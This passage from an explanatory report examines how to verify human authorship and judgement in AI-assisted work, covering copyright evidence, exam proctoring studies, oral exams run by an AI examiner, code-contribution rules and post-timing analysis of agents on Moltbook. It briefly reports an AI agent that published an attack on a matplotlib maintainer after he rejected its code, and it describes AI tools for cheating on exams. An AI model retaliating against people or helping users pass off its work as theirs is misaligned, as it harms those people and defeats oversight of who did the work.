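Condrey thinks recording should be voluntary, with no penalty for declining and other ways to verify authorship, such as an oral defence. He also thinks the raw timings should be deleted once a decision has been made. This seems fair, but a student who plans to cheat will decline too, so the alternative has to be able to detect cheating. Voluntary records may be most useful to students whose essays a detector has wrongly flagged, because they can show, for example, three weeks of drafts.

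### A missing record in Beijing

In copyright, the person who claims to have contributed usually wants the work recorded. A content creator named Zhou lost a case in China for lack of such a record. Zhou had used AI to make a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" and posted it in a group chat while working with a technology company. Zhou later found the company using the picture in its promotions and sued. The company replied that both sides had worked on the source material and the prompts, and that Zhou could not prove any creative process.

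Zhou had no records from the image generator, so tried to recreate the picture with the same software during the lawsuit. The Beijing Internet Court did not accept this, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Zhou had used the software to describe the finished picture in words, which did not reproduce the original prompts. The court ruled for the company and announced the decision on 16 September 2025, after Zhou had lost an appeal.

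The ruling requires anyone who claims copyright in an AI-generated work to explain their creative thinking, the instructions they entered, and how they selected and modified the results, and to support all of this with evidence. Judge Wang Yanjie said useful evidence includes prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selections and changes, and advised creators to keep detailed records. A log from Zhou's account might also have helped with the company's other argument, about who had contributed what.

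Claimants with better evidence have won. The same court first recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in late 2023. According to the technology-law society SCL, it mattered that the claimant had refined the picture through several rounds of prompts and settings and made artistic choices about the result. A court in Changshu later reached a similar decision. But PYMNTS reported that the claimant lost in a case about designs for a "butterfly chair". There was little evidence of creative choices, and identical prompts could not reproduce the original images exactly.

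Because of that randomness, the record has to be made at the time. A novelist who has lost her drafts can still explain why a chapter ends as it does, and can write another in the same manner. But someone who reuses an old prompt will probably get a different picture, which proves little about how they made the first. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* suggests that AI companies should build tools that save prompts and intermediate versions automatically. This would also make the evidence more trustworthy, because a claimant could less easily edit it afterwards.

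Expecting such records for everything people write would be unreasonable, since hardly anyone keeps drafts of an online comment. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* describes a ruling that platforms using algorithms to find and remove AI-generated content must give a reasonable explanation for their decisions, particularly where it would be unreasonable to ask users for evidence of how they created the content.

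### Why a log of prompts is worth less in America

Some of the records that Judge Wang recommended would not help an American claimant. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office takes the position that prompts alone are not enough for authorship, and it compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice. Each attempt gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The time and effort involved are irrelevant, and choosing one picture from many does not make the user its author.

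The Office illustrates this with a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting and style. The system filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the system produced a very different cat.

Some disagreed, including one group whose comments to the Office compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps adding paint until the picture matches the one in their head. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, also argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Authors Guild took the opposite view and compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel.

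The roulette comparison goes too far, because a user who sees what is wrong with a picture can ask for something different, while a gambler cannot use one spin to improve the next. But the Office's main point is that the system still decides most of what appears in the picture, and a long list of revisions does not show otherwise. This is why Jason Allen's 624 prompts were not enough. The Office says it might reach a different conclusion if future tools give users more control.

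American claimants do better with a record of things they made themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a realistic version. The Office registered only the parts of the drawing that remained clearly visible in the result. It refused to register another picture, in which the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* was applied to the applicant's own photograph, partly because the photograph was not clearly visible in the output. For a comic book that combined AI pictures with human text, the registration covered the text and the arrangement but not the pictures.

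The original drawing and the versions before and after each edit are the natural evidence for claims like these. The Office does not require a full log to register a work, but applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe what the human author contributed. The log becomes useful if somebody disputes that description.

### Recording decisions

For both the Beijing court and the Copyright Office, a record of decisions helps a claimant more than a record of typing, though the two disagree about which decisions count. A record of decisions is also more useful for written work. Suppose the inspector's AI system writes that a saw has no guard, and she replies that it has one but the hinge is broken. A saved conversation would show that she supplied information the system lacked and that the report changed because of it, whereas a keystroke log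 would show little more than a few seconds of typing.

A useful record would keep the person's instructions, the drafts they rejected, the corrections they made and the machine's output at each stage. Much of this already exists in chat histories and saved versions, and it can be kept without measuring pauses in anyone's typing. Such a record also works for people who dictate, type with one finger or draft on paper, as long as they keep the drafts.

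The content of the decisions matters more than their number, because anyone who knows that a court wants to see rejected drafts can reject three without reading them. A correction that depends on having been in the factory is harder to fake.

Accepting an agent's work leaves much less evidence of human judgement than changing it. If the landlord moves her agent's second choice above its first and gives a reason, the record is good evidence that she exercised judgement. But if she studies the ranking for an hour and accepts it, the record may show only that she opened the applications and pressed "send" an hour later.

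## Watching the person during the task

*Proctoring* means supervising people while they work, either in the room or remotely through a camera and software. It is meant to check two things that a keystroke log can't show: whether the right person is at the keyboard, and whether somebody is telling them what to type. Nearly all the evidence on proctoring comes from exams, where the task lasts an hour or two and the rules usually ban outside help.

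### How remote proctoring works

A remote exam typically begins with the student showing an identity document to the webcam. The student then turns the camera around the room so that a reviewer can look for notes or other people. Next, the software locks the browser so that the exam fills the screen and the student can't open other tabs or programs. The webcam and microphone record until the end, while the software logs events such as copying text or leaving the exam page.

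*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio, a widely used program, turns these signals into flags. It gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the examiner can decide how much sound, head movement and other signals count towards it. By default, a score of up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high. The program also counts "abnormalities", which are differences between a student's behaviour and the group's average.

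Finally, the teacher or an employee of the proctoring company looks at the flagged recordings. Some companies have staff watch live instead. The flags exist mainly to save labour, since 1,000 students sitting a two-hour exam produce 2,000 hours of video.

A flag for abnormal behaviour means only that the student was unusual. In the study by Bergmans and colleagues, some honest students got many flags because their street was noisy, they were restless, or they looked down to work on paper.

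### The Twente experiment

Bergmans and colleagues tested how often Proctorio catches cheating by paying 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to take a test modelled on one from their first year. Six students agreed to cheat using methods they chose themselves. Five agreed to act nervously but answer honestly, to test whether nervousness set off false alarms, and the other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Six members of staff then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student, without knowing who had which role.

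The software flagged nobody. The reviewers caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

| | Cheaters caught (of 6) | Highest hit rate compatible with this | Honest students suspected (of 24) | Highest false alarm rate compatible with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 39% | 0 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 1 | 58% | 1 | 18% |

On the default settings, the highest suspicion score was 51, so no recording counted as highly suspicious. The researchers also tried a rule recommended at Eindhoven University of Technology, that staff should always review the most suspicious fifth of recordings. Only one of the six cheaters was in that fifth, while a random fifth would have included 1.2 of them on average. The researchers then adjusted the settings for each cheater in turn, knowing who they were, and still could not get three of the six into the top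 fifth.

The reviewers could see the software's scores, so their result is not independent of the software. They watched a recording in full only if it scored above 30, and just spot-checked those that scored 20 or less. They found full recordings so boring that they all began clicking on the highlights instead. Many room scans were blurry or left out the desk. Some identity photos were too unclear for the reviewer to recognise the student, which is a serious weakness because it should be easy to confirm who took the exam.

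### What six cheaters can show

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's hit rate is "very close to zero". Six cases can't establish that. If the true hit rate is *h*, the chance of missing all six cheaters is

(1 − *h*)⁶,

which stays above 5% until *h* reaches about 39% (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, one-sided, the result is therefore compatible with any hit rate from zero to 39%. It does rule out a program that catches most cheating of this kind. The other limits in the table come from the same reasoning.

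The reviewers' rates are just as rough, and would not be good enough even if they were exact. In an exam taken by 1,000 students, 30 of them cheating, the reviewers would suspect 5 of the cheaters and about 40 honest students, so only about one in nine of the students they suspected would have cheated.

These six were probably harder to catch than most cheaters. They knew a lot about computers, could plan together and focused on technical methods. They also faced no penalty if caught, so they may have looked calmer than a student whose degree was at risk. But a smaller, informal test at Twente had already suggested that the software was bad at detecting simple cheating too.

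Proctorio's spokesperson, David Lux, responded by referring the technology site Motherboard to three other studies, which he described as "multi-disciplinary and with a more robust sample size". His criticism of the sample size was fair, and the researchers had acknowledged that limitation themselves. But as Motherboard explained, none of the three studies was a controlled experiment or tested whether the software catches cheaters. They used surveys or statistical models to study how common cheating was and what students thought of proctoring.

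### Deterrence and the score gap

A camera can deter cheating even if it catches nobody. Most of the Twente students believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and none of the six cheaters tried anything as obvious as conferring with a friend beside them. Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo because it helps only if people think it works. The comparison is a little unfair, since a student who is too worried to cheat has still done the exam honestly. But the worry may fade as students learn how seldom the software catches anyone.

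Researchers usually look for deterrence by comparing scores with and without proctoring. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for 147 students in nine groups taking the same online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. After allowing for differences between tests and groups, scores were 17 points out of 100 lower when a camera was recording (95% confidence interval 15 to 20). Students used about 20% of the allotted time on recorded tests and 41% on unrecorded ones, as one would expect if some looked up answers when no camera was on. A locked browser without a camera did not lower scores, but only one group used it, so that result may be due to the instructor.

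Most later studies also found lower scores with proctoring. *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues) again found lower quiz scores with proctoring software, and larger gaps on the most difficult quizzes. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies of about 100,000 people and found that unproctored scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher. The gap was smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to find online. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) found 14 more recent studies that compared scores. Proctored scores were lower in nine and no different in two, and the other three had mixed results.

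A lower score under proctoring is only indirect evidence that people cheat without it. Some people may do worse because a camera makes them nervous. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, studied 631 students and found that those prone to test anxiety got lower exam scores. The groups may also differ because some students drop out. In the medical terminology course, 15 of the 80 students in groups with proctored tests dropped out, compared with 7 of 100 in the other groups, and nobody asked them why.

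Alessio and colleagues say that they did not measure cheating. Only five of the recent studies that Scherrer and colleagues reviewed looked for it directly, and those generally found little. One found more cheating with proctoring than without.

Researchers also disagree about how much a score gap matters. In *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (2023), Chan and Ahn compared the scores of nearly 2,000 students who took both in-person and unproctored online exams in spring 2020, when the pandemic moved their courses online. The scores correlated at 0.59, so students who did well in person also tended to do well at home. Newton objected that the unproctored scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher. In *Reply to Newton* (2023), Chan and Ahn answered that a university can correct for higher scores by moving the grade boundaries or setting harder exams.

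Raising grade boundaries to offset cheating works only if everyone gains about equally from it. If only some students cheat, the higher boundaries penalize the others. A correlation of 0.59 can't rule out widespread cheating, because the correlation would be the same if every student cheated and gained ten points. Chan and Ahn mention the possibility that practically everyone cheats.

### Exam scores since ChatGPT

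Chan and Ahn's data come from before students had ChatGPT. In 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave a take-home midterm, was suspicious of the high marks, and held the final exam in person. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses the marks of the 59 students who finished the course. Their average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. Another 27 students had dropped the course or skipped the final. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

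The correlation between midterm and final marks was 0.06, so a student's midterm mark was almost no help in predicting their final mark. Innocent causes such as nerves or a harder paper could explain the fall in the average, but the better students should then still tend to do better on both exams. Topaz and Bahl estimate that the correlation in that case should be roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

The result would make sense if many of the midterm answers were not the students' own work, or if the final exam tested quite different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the marks are not enough to determine which of these happened, or to identify any student who used AI.

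*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, between different types of question within the same test. It used 12.2 million response times from ALEKS, a mathematics placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Some questions were word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Others required the student to read and adjust a graph on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

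Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised sessions but didn't change in supervised ones. On a small set of randomly assigned questions, the odds of answering word problems correctly, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it.

Nerves could make all supervised students slower or less accurate, but would not explain why the change affected one type of question and began when ChatGPT came out. This is the strongest evidence here that supervision keeps AI out of a test. However, it only describes a population, since the researchers never observed anyone using AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

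### Agents and remote interviews

The graph problems may not stay difficult for AI. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that systems able to control a browser could weaken the distinction between the two types of question. Such an agent could in principle complete an entire online course under the student's login, including the reading, quizzes and discussion posts. Proctoring the final exam would not show who did the rest of the course, although a student who had relied on an agent might do badly.

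In a remote job interview, the employer can see and hear the candidate, which is reasonable evidence that somebody is there. But an AI system can listen to the questions and suggest answers on the candidate's screen. A candidate who reads those answers aloud is present throughout but contributes very little.

Proctoring software was not designed to detect help from AI. According to *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025), most research on detecting cheating in online exams concerns physical behaviour, and very few studies look for signs of AI help in how people work through the questions. Developers have built AI tools specifically for cheating in online exams.

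### Examiners who gave up on remote tests

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accounting body, introduced remote exams during the pandemic and has now largely ended them. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA stopped selling most remote on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and has held its scheduled exams in centres since March 2026. Students in countries without a centre can still take them remotely, and one diploma, in sustainability, can still be taken remotely everywhere.

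The reason ACCA gives there is concern about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves", with no mention of AI. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a law firm article, reports that AI tools had brought cheating to what ACCA called a "tipping point". ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, had concluded that the safeguards could no longer keep up with the cheating, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

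ACCA handles its own misconduct cases, so its loss of confidence deserves some weight. But its explanation doesn't include figures on how many cheats its remote supervision caught or missed, so the decision can't be used to estimate a detection rate. ACCA also still accepts remote exams where it has no centre, presumably because students there would otherwise have no exam.

The change makes it harder for some students to get to an exam. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes complaints that Northern Ireland has only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall have none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip.

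Universities are divided over unsupervised exams. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called online exams "a waste of time" (Cawley, 2026, *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*). But a provost argues in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that pen-and-paper exams are a poor test of students' skills. That may well be true for skills that graduates will use with AI, but it doesn't make unsupervised exams better evidence of who did the work.

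### Test centres

A remote proctor has to rely on the candidate's own computer and room. At a test centre, which provides both, staff can compare the candidate's face with an identity document in person and see the whole desk, and the candidate can't prepare the computer beforehand.

The ALEKS result supports this kind of supervision, because the supervised sessions took place in campus test centres with human proctors. It does not show that a webcam at home would have worked as well. In *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* (Dalrymple, 2026), an executive at the testing company PSI argues that several layers of security can make remote exams trustworthy. PSI has compared remote proctoring with test centres, but according to PSI's *Will online proctoring impact our test scores*, the remote candidates in its 2017 study sat at kiosks, which are probably closer to a test centre than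 to a student's bedroom.

Test centres now also have to deal with smart glasses, which can show candidates an AI system's output. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) believes that wearable AI has dealt traditional exams a death blow. That seems premature, because the invigilators who supervise exams in person can ask to inspect a pair of glasses, unlike someone watching through a webcam. *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the head of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said it must "move really fast" on the threat. Ofqual has since told exam boards to train invigilators before next summer's GCSEs and A-levels, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026).

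### Why this does not extend to ordinary work

A well-run test centre gives good evidence that a particular person was there and fair evidence that they worked without help. Ordinary work is much harder to supervise. A safety inspector, for example, would need somebody to follow her around the factory. A firm with 1,000 employees who each work 1,700 hours a year would have 1.7 million hours to watch, many of which would include private calls or confidential documents.

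Exam supervision is also designed to detect outside help, which most employers now allow. If the landlord may use an agent to rank applicants, finding an AI system on her screen doesn't show whether she considered the applications. A video of her facing the screen for an hour doesn't show this either, because it would look much the same if she were thinking about something else.

Supervision may still be practical for a few short steps where a mistake would be serious. The AI Act, for example, requires two competent people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. A supervisor in the room could establish that two people looked at the match and did not confer. But both people would see the machine's suggestion on the screen, and the supervisor could not tell whether either had done more than agree with it.

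## Questioning the person about the work

Questioning can detect judgement that left no trace in the work or in any log. A supervisor could, for example, ask the two people who confirmed a biometric match why they agreed with it. A landlord who spent an hour studying her agent's ranking of the applications and then sent its draft unchanged can probably say why the runner-up came second. If she approved the draft without opening anything, she probably can't, unless she has read the applications since.

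### What to ask

The examiner should know the work well and not reveal the questions in advance. The examiner should ask the person to do something with the work rather than summarize it, because anyone who has skimmed it can give a summary. For example, the examiner could ask the safety inspector why she recommended a new hinge for the saw guard instead of a new guard, or what she would change if the factory started running the saw at night. The examiner could also give her the report with one wrong figure and ask her to find it.

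Someone who had only studied her report could prepare for most of these questions. It would be harder to prepare for questions about what she left out, such as where the saw stood or who showed her round. But the examiner has to be able to check those answers, because a made-up answer, given confidently, can sound just like a memory.

TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide for investigators from Australia's higher education regulator, includes both kinds of question. Its interview template asks students to explain the assignment in their own words and define terms they used. It also asks what computer and software they used, which the investigator can compare with data stored in the file. If the file lists a different author, the student has to say who that is. ECU's *Interview Guide for Serious Academic Misconduct*, from Edith Cowan University in Western Australia, allows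 up to an hour and recommends that a subject expert who is not on the panel ask the questions about content.

### Interviews with suspected students

It is hard to say how often such interviews reach the right answer. TEQSA notes that universities rarely publish data on their investigations.

Rogerson gives one of the fuller accounts in *Detecting contract cheating in essay and report submissions*. She interviewed postgraduates whose work had struck her as odd, and asked some of them to show her how they had found their references. Although she considers vehement denials likely, many of the students seemed relieved to admit what they had done. The questions also cleared one student, whose English had improved suspiciously between two assignments. The student understood the material very well and explained that their spouse, a native speaker, had edited the second one.

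Rogerson treats the conversations as confirmation that the other students had cheated. But she questioned only students whose work already looked wrong, so we can't tell from her account how interviews would work on a student who had bought a good essay. She also doesn't report what share of the students confessed.

In a study of another class, investigators had direct evidence that eight of 184 postgraduate management students had cheated together on an online quiz, and circumstantial evidence against another 49. Of those 49, 28 (57%) confessed. The other 21 may have been innocent or may have cheated without confessing. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were less likely to confess, so a confession rate depends partly on who the suspects are.

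Confessions are also less reliable when the university rewards them. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) offers some students a less formal alternative to an investigation, which its *Courageous Conversations* describes as a chance to be honest in a supportive setting. The approach grew out of a case in which UNSW told every student on a course that it had strong evidence of contract cheating and encouraged those involved to confess, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheating ‘a learning opportunity’ for students*. Students who honestly admit to cheating no longer face the heaviest penalties. TEQSA's guide calls the approach highly effective but gives no figures, and its author, Kane Murdoch, headed the UNSW unit that contacted those students.

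Suppose an innocent student thinks there is a 10% chance that the university will expel her if she denies the accusation, while a false admission would only make her fail one course. If she considers expulsion more than ten times as bad as failing the course, admitting is the safer choice. A university that counts every admission as a confirmed case may therefore count some innocent students as guilty.

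The Deakin experiments were useful because the researchers already knew the origin of the work, which isn't true of any of these accounts. A similar test of questioning would be fairly easy to run. Half the participants could write an essay, and the other half could study an AI-written one for an evening. Examiners who didn't know who was in which group would then question everyone.

### New York University's AI examiner

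Oral exams test every student, not only those under suspicion, but they take a lot of staff time for a large class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, tried to solve this with an AI examiner. Students in a New York University course on managing AI products had been handing in good written work, but many could not explain a single decision in it when teachers questioned them in class.

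The AI examiner ran the course's final exam for two groups of students, who filmed themselves taking it at home. It first asked about the student's project, including the choice of data and how the product might fail, and then discussed a business case from the course. Afterwards three language models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, each scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. They read each other's scores and reasons and could then change their own.

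| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Grading cost per student | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Identical scores from all three models, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| Identical scores from all three models, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before and after discussion | 0.52, then 0.86 | 0.65, then 0.90 |

The grading cost excludes the voice service, which came with a $99 monthly subscription. Including one month of the subscription brings the cost to about $3.00 per student in the first group and $3.60 in the second. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for 36 students, or $21 per student. Writing a new exam also took Ipeirotis and Rizakos four to eight hours.

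Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The models reached that level only after reading each other's reasons, when they were no longer independent. Before that, in the first group, Gemini gave an average score of 16.3 out of 20 and Claude gave 13.0.

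Agreement also doesn't show that the grades were right. The instructor graded the first group too and was about as lenient as Gemini, but accepted most of the other models' stricter scores after reading the evidence they quoted. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe this comparison as informal. They also cite reviews by Memon and colleagues (2010) and Nallaya and colleagues (2024) to support the view that oral exams are more reliable when human examiners share a marking scheme and agree on the criteria beforehand.

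The AI examiner was supposed to pick one of eight business cases at random, but in the first week it picked the same one in six of seven exams, so early students could have told their friends what to prepare. In spring 2026, ordinary software picked the case instead, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

The exam had weaknesses as a check on who did the project. According to Fortune's *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (2026), the project was done in groups, so a student could have learned from teammates about decisions they had no part in. The examiner had only a summary of the project and could not ask about a particular slide. It also gave clues to students who stumbled, which is good teaching but makes bluffing easier. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that they could not fully prevent a second AI system from feeding a student answers through a headset.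 An examiner in the same room could at least look for a headset.

### Nerves and second languages

In surveys that most of the students answered, 70% of the first group and 66% of the second agreed that the exam had tested their real understanding. But 83% of the first group found it more stressful than a written exam, as did 63% of the second. The first version often asked several questions at once and interrupted with "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence. It also spoke in a voice cloned from a professor's conference speech, which students found aggressive. The researchers tried to fix all of this before the second group's exam, though the interruptions persisted. Because they made several changes at once, it isn't clear which one reduced the stress.

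Some students with special arrangements for anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams, but one international student who knew the material struggled with "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Ipeirotis and Rizakos did not test whether any group of students got lower marks than it deserved.

Hesitation could do more harm in a misconduct interview, where a suspicious panel may mistake it for guilt. But Rogerson notes that some international students explain what they have learned better in speech than in writing, and the student with the helpful spouse might have had no other way to clear their name. A university could offer written questions to people who find speaking difficult, but those who answer at home can get help from an AI system.

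### What a good answer is evidence of

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that students cannot improvise consistent answers about work they did not do. They accept that a student who rehearses thoroughly enough will pass, but reply that such a student has learned the material. That is a good answer for a course, where learning is the aim. But because a student can pass by rehearsing, passing the exam is weak evidence that the student did the work.

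Good answers about a piece of work are weak evidence that a person did it if they could have studied it carefully instead. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of people who did the work answer well, compared with 80% of those who only studied it carefully and 20% of those who handed it in unread. Starting from even odds, good answers raise the chance that the person did the work to 82% if the alternative is that they never read it (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5). If the alternative is that they studied it, the chance rises only to 53% (a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1).

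Bad answers are stronger evidence than good ones, at least while memories are fresh. With the same figures, they are 8 times as likely (0.8 / 0.1) from someone who handed the work in unread as from someone who did it. If only half of those who did the work could still answer well a year later, the ratio would fall to 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5).

A university also has to decide whom to question. In the class of 1,000 with 30 bought essays, suppose none of the 30 buyers has read theirs. If the university questions everyone, 24 buyers and 97 honest students will answer badly, so only one in five of those who answer badly will have bought their essay. If it questions only students flagged by markers as accurate as those in the first Deakin study, about 15 of the 19 buyers and 4 of the 39 honest students will answer badly. About four in five of those who answer badly will then be buyers, but the university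 will miss half of the bought essays. The calculation also assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, since a weak student may both write a strange essay and explain it badly.

### Answering for code

Being unable to prove who did the work matters less when a rule is mainly meant to ensure that somebody can answer for the result. Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, has a rule like this. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who review proposed changes to its code, says that a person must be involved in every submission of new code and be able to "demonstrate understanding of the changes". He described the rule in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026, reproduced by the AI Incident Database), a post about an AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code.

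Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* makes contributors responsible for what they submit and forbids them to use AI output they don't fully understand. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, has a similar *AI Tool Use Policy*. Contributors must read and review everything an AI system wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it during the review.

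Shambaugh explains in a follow-up post, also in the AI Incident Database, that matplotlib's rule is meant to reduce the burden on volunteers. When contributors submit code they haven't read, volunteers have to do the checking for them. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that most of the low-quality submissions still came from people using chatbots or agents rather than from agents acting alone. A few questions about the code should catch many of those people. If somebody passes by studying the code first, it does little harm, because the project then has a contributor who understands it.

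Maintainers cannot check every rule by asking about the code, though. Matplotlib also bans agents from submitting changes or posting comments directly, and tells people not to use AI for problems they couldn't solve without it. Someone could break both rules and still explain the code well.

Code review also usually happens in writing, over hours or days, so a contributor can paste a maintainer's question into a chatbot and send back the answer. LLVM discourages this, but neither policy provides for a live conversation. LLVM gives maintainers a standard reply for submissions they think break the rules, which asks the contributor to explain why the submission is worth reviewing. This saves the maintainer time, but a chatbot can write the explanation too.

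### Two coders

Suppose Ana and Ben submit the same change to a charting program. The program used to measure every text label each time it redrew a chart, and the change makes it measure each label once and reuse the result until the font changes. Ana had noticed that one of her charts was slow, asked an AI system for a fix, and rejected its first version because it mixed up bold and ordinary labels. Ben told an agent to find something to improve. The agent wrote the change and submitted it from his account, and Ben studied it carefully the next evening.

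| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| How does the change work? | Explains it | Explains it |
| What if labels could also be rotated? | Works it out | Works it out |
| Where is the mistake in this altered copy? | Finds it | Finds it |
| What did you reject, and why? | Describes the problem with bold labels | Has to invent something or consult the agent's log |
| Which chart was slow? | Sends the original file | Has no such chart, but could make one |

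The first three questions would expose a coder who had never read the change, but they can't distinguish Ana from Ben. The last two can, provided the maintainer can check the answers, for example against Ana's saved conversation with the AI system. But if the agent had also tried and rejected a version that mixed up bold labels, Ben could find this in its log and give the same answer as Ana. After eight months, Ana may have forgotten about the bold labels, and Ben would do better than her if he had reread the log the night before.

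A maintainer who only wants someone to fix the code when it breaks can rely on Ben as much as on Ana. But Ben would have broken LLVM's rule, because he hadn't read the change when it went in for review. If he had studied it a day earlier, he would have met that part of the rule, and his answers to the maintainer would have been the same.

The same problem arises with decisions about people, which the ICO expects a human to review while the review can still affect the outcome. A manager who approved a dismissal without reading the file can study it the night before an interview and defend the decision well. It would be better to question him before the dismissal takes effect. If he has to study the file to answer, he will at least have read it while he can still change his mind.

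## Activity patterns that separate a self-running agent from a directed one

Questioning works only if it reaches a person. An agent's account may not name the person who runs it, and if a maintainer asks about a code change, the agent can write the reply. But outsiders can usually see when an account was active, and researchers have tried to use those times to tell which agents ran by themselves and which had a person prompting them.

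### Agents on a timer

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit whose users are supposed to be AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, news outlets were widely reporting posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans or declared hostility to humans. Readers couldn't tell whether the agents had produced these ideas unprompted or their operators had told them what to post.

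A study published that February tried to use the timing of posts on Moltbook to tell self-running agents from directed ones. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its operator's computer. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a list of tasks, and Moltbook told agents to put visiting the site on that list. According to the study, these visits had to be at least four hours apart. An agent running on its own should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while one that posts when its operator tells it to should post irregularly.

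The study measured this with the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps between posts with their average length:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

An account that leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5 = 0.71 hours and the coefficient of variation is 0.71 / 4 = 0.18. A second account leaves gaps of 1, 1, 12 and 2 hours. The mean is again 4, but the squared differences are 9, 9, 64 and 4, which average 21.5, so the standard deviation is 4.64 hours and the coefficient is 1.16.

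The study classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for a classification. Of those, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear.

The study also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the first account that posted about each. None of the six accounts was clearly autonomous. In *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of Moltbook agents, Lewis (2026) agrees with press reports that people seeking attention were behind many of the site's manifestos and cults. That may be true, but the tracing is weak evidence for it. Two of the six accounts had posted too little to classify, and four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

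*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a very different estimate for the same site over almost the same two weeks. Based on posting patterns and profile disclosures, it estimates that humans steered 15% to 20% of active posters to some degree. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives no estimate because Moltbook does not verify who or what operates an account.

### The shutdown test

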